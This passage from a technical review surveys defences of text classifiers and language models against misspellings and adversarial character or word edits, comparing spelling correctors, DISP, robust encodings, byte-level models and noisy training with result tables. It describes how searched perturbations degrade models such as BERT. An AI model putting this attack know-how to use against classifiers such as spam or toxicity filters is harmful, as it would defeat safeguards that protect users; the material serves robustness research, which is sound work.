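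Protection varies across the four edits. Swaps don't change the word vector, so with the neutral fallback they cause no loss of accuracy beyond the two points already lost on clean text. The other three edits do change the vector, and the recovered share drops to about 0.7. The recogniser was trained on all four edits, so this drop isn't a failure of transfer. The spell checker is a better test of transfer because nobody had adapted it to these attacks. Its recovered share ranges from 0.44 for dropped letters to 0.78 for swaps.

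Spell checking also doesn't help every classifier. Pruthi and colleagues tested a model that reads whole words and treats every misspelling as the same unknown token. Adding the spell checker lowered its accuracy under attack from 58.6% to 55.8%. For a model that reads both words and characters, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 48.5%. A likely reason is that a wrong correction replaces a harmless "unknown" with a real word, and different misspellings can produce different real words, which gives the attacker more options.

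### Misspellings outside the design

Pruthi and colleagues' attacker edits one or two words per sentence and never changes a word's first or last letter. Later work removed these limits one at a time.

*Robust Encodings* (2020) tested an attack that can make one edit in every word but must keep the first and last letters fixed. A film review has about 5 million variants on average under the old rule and about 10⁹⁷ under the new one. That is too many to search, so the attack builds up its edits word by word and keeps only the five most promising versions at each step. Even with this limited search, it reduced the accuracy of BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector from 78.2% on unaltered text to 35.3%, averaged over six language-understanding tasks. An alternative that gives a word and its likely misspellings one shared code reached 71.3% under the same attack.

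The ban on editing first and last letters mattered just as much. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) retested the corrector and found that it protects BERT only when the attacker respects such limits. Without them, the attack succeeded on every text. This is unsurprising, since the first and last letters fill two of the word vector's three blocks and the recogniser never saw a misspelling in those letters during training.

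*BERT-Defense* (2021) reports that the same corrector, trained on simple typos such as swaps and dropped letters, also fails to generalise to a benchmark with a wider range of character-level attacks. The defence therefore transfers poorly even among misspellings when the test includes edits that its designers left out.

### Detecting altered words and restoring them

A spelling corrector should be of little use against swapped words, because replacing "beautiful" with "gorgeous" introduces no spelling error. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* and proposed DISP, a defence against both misspellings and swapped words.

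DISP first uses a BERT-based detector to classify each token, in context, as altered or unaltered. For each token flagged as altered, a second BERT model takes the two tokens on either side, with the flagged one blanked out, and estimates a 300-dimensional vector for the missing word. DISP then replaces the flagged token with the known word whose vector is nearest. The replacement need not be the original word, only one with a similar meaning. In one case DISP replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier still gave the right label.

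Zhou and colleagues trained the detector on both character edits and word replacements. To test it, they made 50 altered versions of each film review and kept one that changed the prediction. If none did, they kept the one that left the classifier least confident. The SST-2 accuracies below are in per cent, and the recovered shares are calculated from them.

| | Clean | Letter inserted | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Random word | Word with a nearby vector |
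|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 92.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 65.6 |
| Spelling correction | 91.7 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 59.9 | 70.0 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| DISP after spelling correction | 92.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Recovered share, spelling correction | – | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Recovered share, DISP | – | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

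Spelling correction was the best of the existing methods on character edits but the worst on word replacements, behind data augmentation and adversarial training. The share it recovered fell from between 0.61 and 0.95 on character edits to about 0.16 on word replacements. The small remaining gain may occur because any rewriting can disturb an attack that only just succeeded.

The last column is a rough stand-in for synonym swaps. Words with nearby vectors often have related meanings, but Zhou and colleagues' example turns "moviemaking at its best" into "moviemaking at its way", which removes the praise. No defence could recover the original label from the altered text in every such case, so none can reach a share of 1 in that column.

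DISP does better on replaced words because it was trained on them, so it is a broader defence but not evidence of transfer. Zhou and colleagues did test transfer between datasets. With a detector and estimator trained on long IMDb reviews, overall accuracy on the short SST-2 reviews was 80.1%, against 80.8% with the original detector and estimator. Both datasets contain film reviews, so this is an easy change of source.

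They also separated the errors of the two models. Replacing every word the detector flagged with the true original raised overall accuracy from 80.8% to 84.3%, still eight points below clean accuracy. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from altered words that the detector misses.

When there is little context, DISP's estimator can replace a misspelled word with the wrong one. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the last word with "that", and the classifier labelled the negative review positive. A spelling corrector would probably have fixed this typo, which may be why running one before DISP works better on SST-2 than using either alone.

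### When the unusual word is correct

The neutral fallback looks like the best choice on film reviews, but it lowered accuracy on paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues retrained their recognisers for this task and tested BERT on 200 pairs. On unaltered text, accuracy was 89.0% both without a defence and with pass-through, but 84.0% with the neutral fallback. The corrector had changed correctly spelled names. Replacing an actor's name with "a" rarely matters in a film review, but two sentences in a paraphrase task may differ only in a name, and they become identical if both names are replaced with "a".

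A five-point loss on 200 pairs amounts to ten pairs, so its exact size is uncertain. However, the preferred fallback changes with the task. Under one adversarial edit, BERT scored 60.0% undefended, 82.5% with the neutral fallback and 84.5% with pass-through. With two edits, the neutral fallback was ahead again, by one point. Pass-through repairs known words and leaves the rest unchanged, so it would suit a developer who expects many names and few determined attackers.

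In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a standard spelling corrector often changed words that needed no change. On SST-2 reviews with one inserted letter, it found 94% of the altered words, but only about half of the words it flagged had been altered. On IMDb reviews, which average 262 words, only about 4% of the flagged words had been altered, mostly because a long review with one altered word offers hundreds of chances for a false alarm. These false alarms reduced accuracy. Spelling correction lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews from 94.3% to 91.9%, but by only 0.6 points on the much shorter SST-2 reviews.

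The problem also occurs with newer correctors and outside text classification. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that turn written commands into robot movements, describes how a spelling corrector can change a rare but valid object name in clean input into a more common word when the name is missing from its vocabulary.

Even a real deviation from standard spelling may be worth keeping. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes writers who stretch "wow" into "woooow" for emphasis, which can help a sentiment classifier. "Labour" and "labor" are each correct in different countries, and normalising dialect can remove information that a task needs. A later section covers defences for slang and dialect, which are designed with these cases in mind.

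### Rules that undo a known trick

Some alterations are so regular that a simple rule can reverse them. Bhalerao and colleagues identified ten ways users disguise posts and wrote two rules that deal with five of them.

One rule handles characters inserted between letters. It joins runs of single letters, so that "l i k e" becomes "like". It then looks for words in which at least half the characters are neither letters nor digits and the same one recurs at every other position, as in "t-e-x-t", and deletes that character. It also removes zero-width spaces, which are invisible on screen. The other rule replaces look-alike characters with plain ones, using a public list of confusable characters and 38 combinations that imitate a letter, such as "/\\" for "A".

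The rules do not help with the other five types, which include neighbouring-key errors, swapped letters and randomly placed spaces. These are harder to correct, as "Please lime and share" shows. "Lime" is a correct English word, and the dictionary that Bhalerao and colleagues used contains 26 words one character away from "like", so the intended word can only be identified from context.

They tested the rules on a classifier that detects engagement bait, meaning posts that beg for likes, comments or shares. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random bait post above a random ordinary post. They altered every word longer than two letters in the test posts, picking one of the ten types at random for each word.

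| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts | Altered posts, with rules | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 | 0.37 |
| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.723 | 0.71 |
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 | 0.75 |

FastText builds a word's vector from overlapping fragments of its spelling. This may explain why it recovers so much more than BERT once the rules have cleaned up half the types, since the remaining typos leave most of a word's fragments intact. Noisy training helped much less than the rules in this test. A FastText model trained on 5,000 original and 5,000 altered posts scored 0.649 on altered posts without the rules and 0.750 with them.

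The rules barely affected performance on unaltered posts, where BERT's AUC was 0.713 without them and 0.714 with them. They contain no list of valid words, so they don't change new names or slang just for being unfamiliar. The look-alike rule assumes English text, however, and could damage words from languages that use accents or another script. The rules are an extremely narrow defence, but they do little harm outside their range, and developers can apply them before almost any other method.

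### Correction in front of current models

There is less reason to use a separate spelling corrector now than in 2019, because large language models handle many misspellings themselves. *The Text Classification Pipeline*, a 2025 review, still states that spelling correction generally improves classification, though it may introduce new errors. The evidence it cites for the improvement is from 2006. Few studies seem to have directly tested a spelling corrector in front of a current large model on ordinary classification.

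Larger models need spelling correction less than smaller ones. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into one to sixteen tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly. All the models lost some accuracy, but the larger ones lost less.

Part of the explanation may be that a reasoning model can correct misspellings itself. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) examined the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on problems with typos and shuffled letters. In almost every case, the model rewrote the problem as clean text before solving it. At the two heaviest typo levels, the rewriting failed because the model could no longer work out the words. It also rewrote text containing invisible characters less often, perhaps because nothing in the text looked wrong. A classifier that outputs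 a label without reasoning first cannot rewrite the text this way.

Developers can also explicitly ask a language model to correct the input. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) tested several defences on classification tasks and found that having the model clean up its own input worked best on average. This is the closest recent evidence for correction before classification, but the noise was in the task instructions, not in the texts to be classified. Instructions are also easier to correct than a stranger's comment, because they use ordinary words and their purpose is fairly predictable.

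Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser can choose the wrong word, but it cannot add one because it outputs one word for each word it reads. A generative language model used as a corrector can add words because it writes a new sentence. *LMSpell* (2025), a toolkit for spelling correction with pretrained language models, includes an example in which the model inserted the adjective "public", which was in neither the original sentence nor the expected correction. The toolkit aligns the sentences word by word and counts such additions as errors. A harmless extra adjective may not change a topic label, but one added word can be enough to change the output of a sentiment or toxicity classifier.

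## How the model splits text into pieces

Any typo that a spelling corrector misses causes harm when the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Several defences act at this step so that a misspelled word still gives the model familiar input.

### One wrong letter and one missing word

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, printed the output of BERT's tokenizer for a film review before and after random keyboard errors. The tokenizer keeps each of the review's last three words, "about human nature", whole. In the altered copy, "nature" has become "natuee". BERT's tokenizer first cuts the text at spaces. If a word is not in its vocabulary, it splits off the longest piece at the start of the word that is in the vocabulary, then does the same with the remainder.

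| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| about human nature | about, human, nature |
| about human natuee | about, human, nat, ue, e |
| about nature | about, nature |

The last row is not from the study, but it follows from the same rule. Deleting "human" removes one token and leaves its neighbours unchanged, whereas the wrong letter in "natuee" replaces one meaningful token with three that are unrelated to nature.

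Kumar and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the characters in both the training and test reviews with characters from neighbouring keys. On IMDb, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced and to 0.62 with 10%. On SST-2, it fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and 0.70. They also fine-tuned BERT with a different tokenizer that splits text only at spaces. On a test of sentence similarity, the score on clean text dropped from 0.89 to 0.69 because BERT had no entry for many of the resulting tokens. A pretrained model depends on its tokenizer, so a defence at this step needs either new pretraining or a way to give the model tokens already in its vocabulary.

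A misspelling can also cause errors without splitting the word into more pieces. When *TokSuite* changed "week" to "weak" in the question "The number of days in a week is", six of its 14 models gave the wrong answer, although both words are single tokens.

### Why character errors cost more than missing words

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared the two kinds of damage across 27 models. Nine were sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors. A simple classifier can then give each text the label whose average vector is nearest to the text's own. The other 18 were language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

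Tao and colleagues replaced each character with a random one with probability ε, or deleted each word with probability ε, for values of ε up to 0.5. They scored the embedding models by how well the similarity of two vectors matched human ratings of how similar the sentences were. They then fitted this formula to each model's scores:

score(ε) / score(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here k is how fast the score decays, and 1 − A is the part of the score that noise never removes. For the nine embedding models, A was about 1, so k alone describes the loss.

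| | Word deletion | Character replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate k, nine embedding models | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Share of clean score kept at ε = 0.1 | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Spread between embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Spread between language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The spread is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean, averaged over the noise levels. The formula fits character noise only roughly. With A = 1 and k = 8.70, it predicts that a model keeps 42% of its score at ε = 0.1, but even the worst of the nine models kept 51%.

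For the language models, Tao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much noise changed the probabilities each model gave to the next token. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities with and without noise are identical. The 18 models reacted almost identically to deleted words, but their reactions to changed characters were less alike. Deleted words can still do a lot of harm, as removing 30% of them lowered every embedding model's score by more than a third.

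Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. They counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. Across five tokenizers, character noise changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens as word deletion at ε = 0.1, and about 4 times as many at higher rates.

Part of that ratio comes from how they matched the two kinds of noise. With a 0.1 probability of changing each character and of deleting each word, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error but only a 10% chance of being deleted. The gap is smaller for single edits. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

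The explanation also accounts for the spread between models, because tokenizers with different vocabularies break the same misspelling in different ways. Among models that shared a tokenizer, the spread under character noise dropped from 14.2% to between 5.6% and 8.6%. Broken tokens are only part of the cause, since word edits moved the sentence vector about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens. This is plausible because deleting a word removes its meaning, whereas misspelling it leaves some usable fragments.

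Larger language models did not diverge less under character noise. At 10% noise, the divergence was largest for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (both about 0.36) and smallest for Meta's Llama-2-7B (0.24). This does not contradict the finding that larger models lose less accuracy to a few typos, because divergence measures how far the probabilities move, and they can move a long way without changing the answer.

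### Does training on one kind of noise help with the other?

Tao and colleagues also ran training experiments that bear directly on transfer, beginning with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Eight pretrained models without this training varied widely under word deletion, with k between 2.1 and 9.7. After brief contrastive training on 50,000 sentence pairs, all eight had k between 1.41 and 1.57. Learning to compare meanings had made them more robust to missing words. Under character noise, the spread between the eight fell only from 29.7% to 13.0%.

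Next they gave two copies of BERT the same contrastive training, except that for one copy, half of the pairs matched a clean sentence with a version containing character noise. At 10% character noise, this copy kept 59% of its clean score and the other kept 52%. The recovered share was about 0.15, and the score on clean text was slightly lower. The noisy pairs helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character errors, keyboard errors and deleted words protected against character noise just as well and kept the robustness to missing words.

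The language models behaved differently. Tao and colleagues continued the training of their upper layers on noisy text and measured the divergence again at ε = 0.1:

| Extra training | Divergence under character noise | Divergence under word deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Word noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Training on word noise reduced the effect of character noise as much as training on character noise did. This suggests transfer between two kinds of noise, which the embedding models did not show. The evidence is limited, though, because the figures average nine models for character training and only six for word training. The measure also compares each model with itself, so it would improve if the extra training made the predictions vaguer.

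Accuracy is a stricter test. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, either on clean examples or with character noise in some of them. The accuracies below are percentages, and the recovered shares are calculated from them.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | Recovered share at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topics | Clean | 67 | 67 | 46 | |
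| | Noisy | 68 | 69 | 59 | 0.62 |
| 1.5B, film reviews | Clean | 90 | 79 | 57 | |
| | Noisy | 87 | 77 | 62 | 0.15 |
| 7B, news topics | Clean | 76 | 76 | 61 | |
| | Noisy | 72 | 73 | 66 | 0.33 |
| 7B, film reviews | Clean | 91 | 83 | 55 | |
| | Noisy | 91 | 88 | 74 | 0.53 |

Tao and colleagues highlight the smaller model's gain on news and the larger model's gain on reviews, and state that clean accuracy is preserved. In the other two runs, clean accuracy fell by three and four points, and noisy fine-tuning also gave lower accuracy at ε = 0.1. The gains are largest at ε = 0.3, where only 17% of five-letter words contain no errors. Few real texts have that many errors. These runs tested only character noise, so they don't show whether the defence transfers to other shifts.

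All the noise in the study is random, so the results describe the average case. The study covers only English and open models. It also leaves out paraphrases and changes of content, so it cannot show whether any of this training would help with a new topic or source.

### Models that read characters or bytes

If broken tokens cause much of the damage, typos should do less harm to a model that reads one character at a time. For such a model, "natuee" differs from "nature" in only one of six positions. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a pretrained character-level model, and gave it the same contrastive training as three subword models. At 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words missing instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE still lost 30% of its score to character noise, so typos do harm even to a model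 that doesn't use subword tokens.

A byte-level model reads the bytes that encode the text, usually one per English letter. *TokSuite* compares 14 models that have the same architecture and differ only in their tokenizer. One of them uses the byte-level tokenizer of Google's ByT5. Its accuracy on English questions with typos, scanning errors and missing spaces fell by 14%, barely less than the average fall of 15% across all the models. On English spelling mistakes, such as wrong vowels, its accuracy fell by 6%, against an average of 14%. Each category is based on about 40 basic questions, so small gaps mean little. The byte-level tokenizer also needs 4.4 tokens per English word, compared with about 1.2 for most tokenizers with large vocabularies, so the model must process much longer sequences.

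Newer byte-level models reduce computation by grouping bytes into longer units inside the network. Their developers usually test them on altered text from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the best continuation of a text from four options. The alterations are dropped letters, repeated letters, random capitals, all capitals, and all capitals with spaces between the letters.

- *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports an average advantage of 8 points on altered text over a token-based model trained on the same data.
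- *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) found that all its byte-level models were more robust than a token-based one, although none had trained on noisy text.
- In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on text in capitals, and a token-based Llama 3.2 scored 29.6%. Guessing would give 25%.
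- *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted an existing Llama model to bytes instead of training one from scratch. The converted model beat the original on several kinds of noise.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) used other benchmarks as well, and altered 10% of the characters in each word. Its model, which combines bytes and words, was again more robust than the token-based model, which lost three times as much accuracy on text in capitals.

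Many studies therefore find the advantage under random noise, but they are weaker evidence for text classifiers than their number suggests. Three of the five HellaSwag alterations involve capital letters, and lowercasing all text would undo two of them completely. The tasks are also multiple-choice questions, not sentiment or spam detection.

### Random typos and chosen typos

Pruthi and colleagues' 2019 study of misspellings found that models that read characters were more fragile than models that read whole words. This seems to contradict the results above, but in that study an attacker searched for the most harmful edit, while Tao and colleagues made their changes at random.

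In the film review about a "triumph, relentless and beautiful", the 59 permitted swaps and drops fall in five words. These edits can give a whole-word model only five different inputs, because it represents every misspelling of a word the same way, but they can give a character model 59.

Suppose the character model gets 5% of its possible inputs wrong, the word model gets 15% wrong, and the errors are independent. The character model is then more accurate on a random typo, at 95% against 85%. But an attacker who can try every input finds at least one error among the character model's 59 inputs with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95%, and among the word model's 5 inputs with probability 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. In practice, errors cluster in difficult reviews, so the true gap would be smaller.

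The two studies also used different baselines. Tao and colleagues compared a character model with subword models. In the 2019 study, the subword model, BERT, was less accurate under attack than either the whole-word model or the model that read both words and characters. A developer who mainly expects accidental typos therefore has a reason to choose a character or byte model, but this does not protect against a persistent attacker.

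### One code for similar spellings

Reducing the number of different inputs that an attacker can produce with misspellings helps defend a classifier. *Robust Encodings* does this by sorting the 100,000 most common English words into clusters of similar spellings and giving each cluster one code. The classifier trains on these codes and never receives the original words. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from.

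The study illustrates this with five words: "at", "about", "aunt", "abrupt" and "abet". One edit can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut", so if the two words have different codes, an attacker can switch "aunt" to the code for "at". Giving all five words one code prevents this, but then the classifier can't tell them apart. The method therefore balances two quantities:

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

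fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and B(w) is the set of codes that w and its permitted misspellings can receive. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the position for w and 0 elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the cluster that contains w. Fidelity is therefore low when two common words share a code, but falls only slightly when a rare word shares a code with a common one.

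Suppose that out of 1,000 occurrences of the five words, 600 are "at", 360 "about", 20 "aunt", 15 "abrupt" and 5 "abet". The scores are calculated from these invented frequencies using the formulas. The last column is 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability, the weighting that worked best on film reviews.

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | −1.000 | −0.510 | −0.853 |
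| (at, aunt, abet) and (about, abrupt) | −1.005 | −0.077 | −0.727 |
| Each word alone | −1.050 | 0 | −0.735 |

The middle option has the best combined score. It keeps the two common words apart, and only the rare "abet" has misspellings that can fall in either cluster. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger most improves the combined score, stopping when no merger improves it.

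To use the codes with BERT, the method represents each cluster by its most common word, so BERT receives "aunt" as "at". This avoids the problem that Kumar and colleagues had with new tokenizers, because BERT has already learned representations for every code.

Because there are few codes, a program can also compute the worst case. For 66% of SST-2 reviews, every permitted combination of misspellings produces the same sequence of codes, and most of the others have only a few possible sequences, so the program can check them all. The resulting accuracy is exact, and each review that passes is certified against every permitted misspelling. With one edit allowed in every word, this accuracy was 80.7% on SST-2. Undefended BERT scored 8.7% against a limited search, so the recovered share is about 0.85. Pruthi and colleagues' corrector reached 53.2% against the same search, a share of 0.52.

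Accuracy on clean text fell considerably, from 93.8% to 83.1% on SST-2 and by an average of 10.1 points over six tasks. The largest drop was 15.5 points on the inference dataset MNLI, perhaps because judging whether one sentence follows from another depends more on exact words.

### Random splits during training

A less drastic option keeps the tokenizer's vocabulary but varies how it splits words during training. Many subword tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) randomly skips some of these merges, so a model may receive "revolution" as one token in one pass and as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" in another. This teaches the model what the fragments mean. In machine translation, the method raised quality on misspelled input by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, usually more than the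 gain on clean text.

*Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) later applied the method to pretrained language models and found that moderate dropout helped, while high rates conflicted with what the models had learned. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that randomly splitting correctly spelled text lowered the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on random splits removed most of this loss without lowering accuracy on ordinary splits.

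The direct benefit for a text classifier is limited, because a deployed tokenizer always splits the same string the same way. Someone who can submit text but not tokens can get an unusual split only by changing the text.

Steger and colleagues' results also help to separate the effect of broken tokens from that of wrong letters. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model questions in which the tokenizer made an average of three extra cuts per original token but left every letter intact. Accuracy fell by only one to five points on six ordinary benchmarks, but from 83.8% to 72.3% on a test about the letters inside words. A fairly large model can apparently reassemble most correctly spelled words from their fragments. Much of the damage from typos in such models may therefore come from the wrong letters, which random splitting does not repair.

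### Slang, dialect and synonyms

Character and byte models do not cut slang and other rare words into odd fragments, but they must still have learned what the words mean. In *TokSuite*, the byte-level model lost 6% on familiar English words in historical spellings such as "capitall", compared with an average loss of 20%. On colloquial English it lost 15%, compared with an average of 16%, and on dialects of Farsi, Turkish and Italian it was no better than average overall.

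Random splits might help a little with words built from meaningful parts, such as a technical term with a familiar prefix, but they can't help much with "banger", because its use as praise can't be worked out from "bang" and "er".

Robust encodings are likely to make classifiers worse on text with unusual vocabulary. A word outside the encoding's list of common words gets the code of a listed word if the two are one edit apart, and otherwise becomes a blank. If the list has "angora" but not *Anora*, the title of a 2024 film, the title will get the code for "angora".

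There is no reason to expect any of these methods to help with synonym swaps, which don't break up tokens. On English questions with a word replaced by a similar one, TokSuite's byte-level model lost 8%, compared with an average of 7%. It did better than average in Turkish and slightly worse in Italian. Robust encodings could in principle use clusters of synonyms instead of clusters of spellings. *Robust Encodings* claims that the framework extends easily to such swaps, but its experiments cover only misspellings.

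## Training on noisy text

A developer can also leave misspellings in the text and train the classifier to handle them. This requires no corrector at run time and no new tokenizer, and it works with any alteration that a program can generate without changing the label. Studies disagree on whether it helps with alterations missing from the training data, partly because their training setups differ widely.

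### Two procedures

The simpler procedure is data augmentation:

1. Choose the noise types, such as dropped letters or neighbouring-key errors, and the rate at which they occur.
2. Make altered copies of some or all of the training texts, drawing the noise at random.
3. Give each copy the label of its original.
4. Train on the copies, with or without the clean originals. The copies can stay the same throughout or change with every pass over the data.

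Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search:

1. Train the classifier on clean text.
2. For each training text x, look through the permitted alterations A(x) for the one that gives the current classifier the highest loss.
3. Add this altered text to the training data with the original label.
4. Continue training, then return to step 2, because the updated classifier has different weak points.

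Data augmentation therefore minimises the average loss over the permitted alterations, while adversarial training minimises the highest loss:

augmentation: min over θ of Σᵢ [ mean over x′ in A(xᵢ) of ℓ(x′, yᵢ; θ) ]

adversarial training: min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of ℓ(x′, yᵢ; θ) ]

The search takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to process every candidate. Salman and colleagues ran step 2 only once for their spam filter, which gives a fixed set of altered texts, much as augmentation does. Another form of adversarial training alters the model's word vectors instead of the text, and a later section covers it with the defences against synonym swaps.

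### Training on one noise and testing on another

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on one kind of misspelling and tested them on the others. Their main model builds each word's vector from its characters using filters that respond to short letter sequences. They trained it to translate transcripts of TED talks into English.

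Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training set with a noisy version of the same size, so the model trained on no clean sentences. Depending on its type, the generated noise altered every word or every word of at least four letters. For human errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays and replaced every word that had a listed misspelling, which affected about 40% of the French words.

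The table gives the quality of the translations from French on the 100-point BLEU scale. Rows are training sets and columns are test sets.

| Trained on | Clean | One swap per word | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Neighbouring key | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| One swap per word | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
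| Inner letters shuffled | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Neighbouring key | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Shuffling, keys and human errors mixed | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on. Among the three kinds of scrambling, training on heavier noise helped with milder noise more than the reverse. The model trained on fully shuffled words scored over 39 on both milder kinds. The model trained on single swaps scored 33.6 on words with only their inner letters shuffled, where the model trained on clean text scored 9.7, but it scored only 2.7 on fully shuffled words. This makes sense because shuffling a word can produce a single swap, but most shuffled words are more than one swap away from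 the original.

After training on shuffled words, the model had nearly equal weights within each filter, so each filter roughly added up the letters and ignored their order. This works for any rearrangement but doesn't help with wrong letters, and on keyboard errors the model did even worse than the one trained on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that averages its letter vectors, so scrambling can't affect it. It scored 34.3 on scrambled French but only 4.3 on keyboard errors.

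Training on a mixture of three noise types, with one drawn at random for each sentence, gave the best average over the six test sets in all three source languages. On each test set, however, at least one model with narrower training did better. The mixture's results are weak evidence of transfer, because its training noise covered all the test noises, either directly or through full shuffling.

None of the models trained only on generated noise handled human errors well. The model trained on human errors did, but its training and test errors came from the same list, which has an average of 2.7 misspellings per French word, so some of its score may come from memorising particular misspellings. It also did much worse than the others on clean text.

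### Why generated typos helped in a later study

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They tested their models on human errors collected in the same way, but trained them only on generated noise. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of having a letter deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped. They generated new noise for each pass over the data.

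Adding as many human errors as the list allowed altered 39% of the German words and lowered the BLEU score of a model trained on clean text from 34.2 to 12.5. Training on noisy text raised the score to 23.3, recovering half the loss. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. On clean text, noisy training changed scores by less than 0.7 points in either direction.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the improvement to deleting and inserting letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not done. They checked this by training on each noise type alone and then on the mixture with one type left out. The table gives the resulting changes in BLEU on German text with human errors.

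| Noise type | Added alone to clean training | Removed from the full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted letter | +4.9 | −8.4 |
| Inserted letter | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| Substituted letter | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Swapped letters | +1.6 | −0.3 |

Belinkov and Bisk's analysis supports this explanation. Of about 40 human errors they examined in German, 32% were missing letters and 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". None of the types of noise they generated changes the length of a word, so training on them provided no examples of the most common errors.

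The two studies also differ in other ways, including the model, the amount of clean text and the use of fresh noise in every pass. Most of these differences cannot explain the result on human errors, because the run without deletions kept the clean words and fresh noise but recovered only 11% of the loss, down from 50%. The clean words probably explain why Karpukhin and colleagues' model lost so little performance on ordinary text. These results suggest including letter edits that change a word's length in training noise, and leaving a good part of the text unchanged.

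The gain did not extend to social media. On Reddit posts, noisy training changed the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these posts contain few spelling errors. They differ from the training text in their new words and names, foreign terms, grammar and emoticons, and in shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique", whose meaning a model does not learn from random typos.

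### How much noise, and whether to correct it instead

Karpukhin and colleagues picked their noise rates by hand, whereas Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, estimated theirs from Czech, English, German and Russian writing that teachers or annotators had corrected. Their program imitates eight kinds of error, including missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings and changed word order, with separate rates for each group of writers. The share of words with errors ranges from 4.7% for English-speaking students to 22.1% for people learning Czech.

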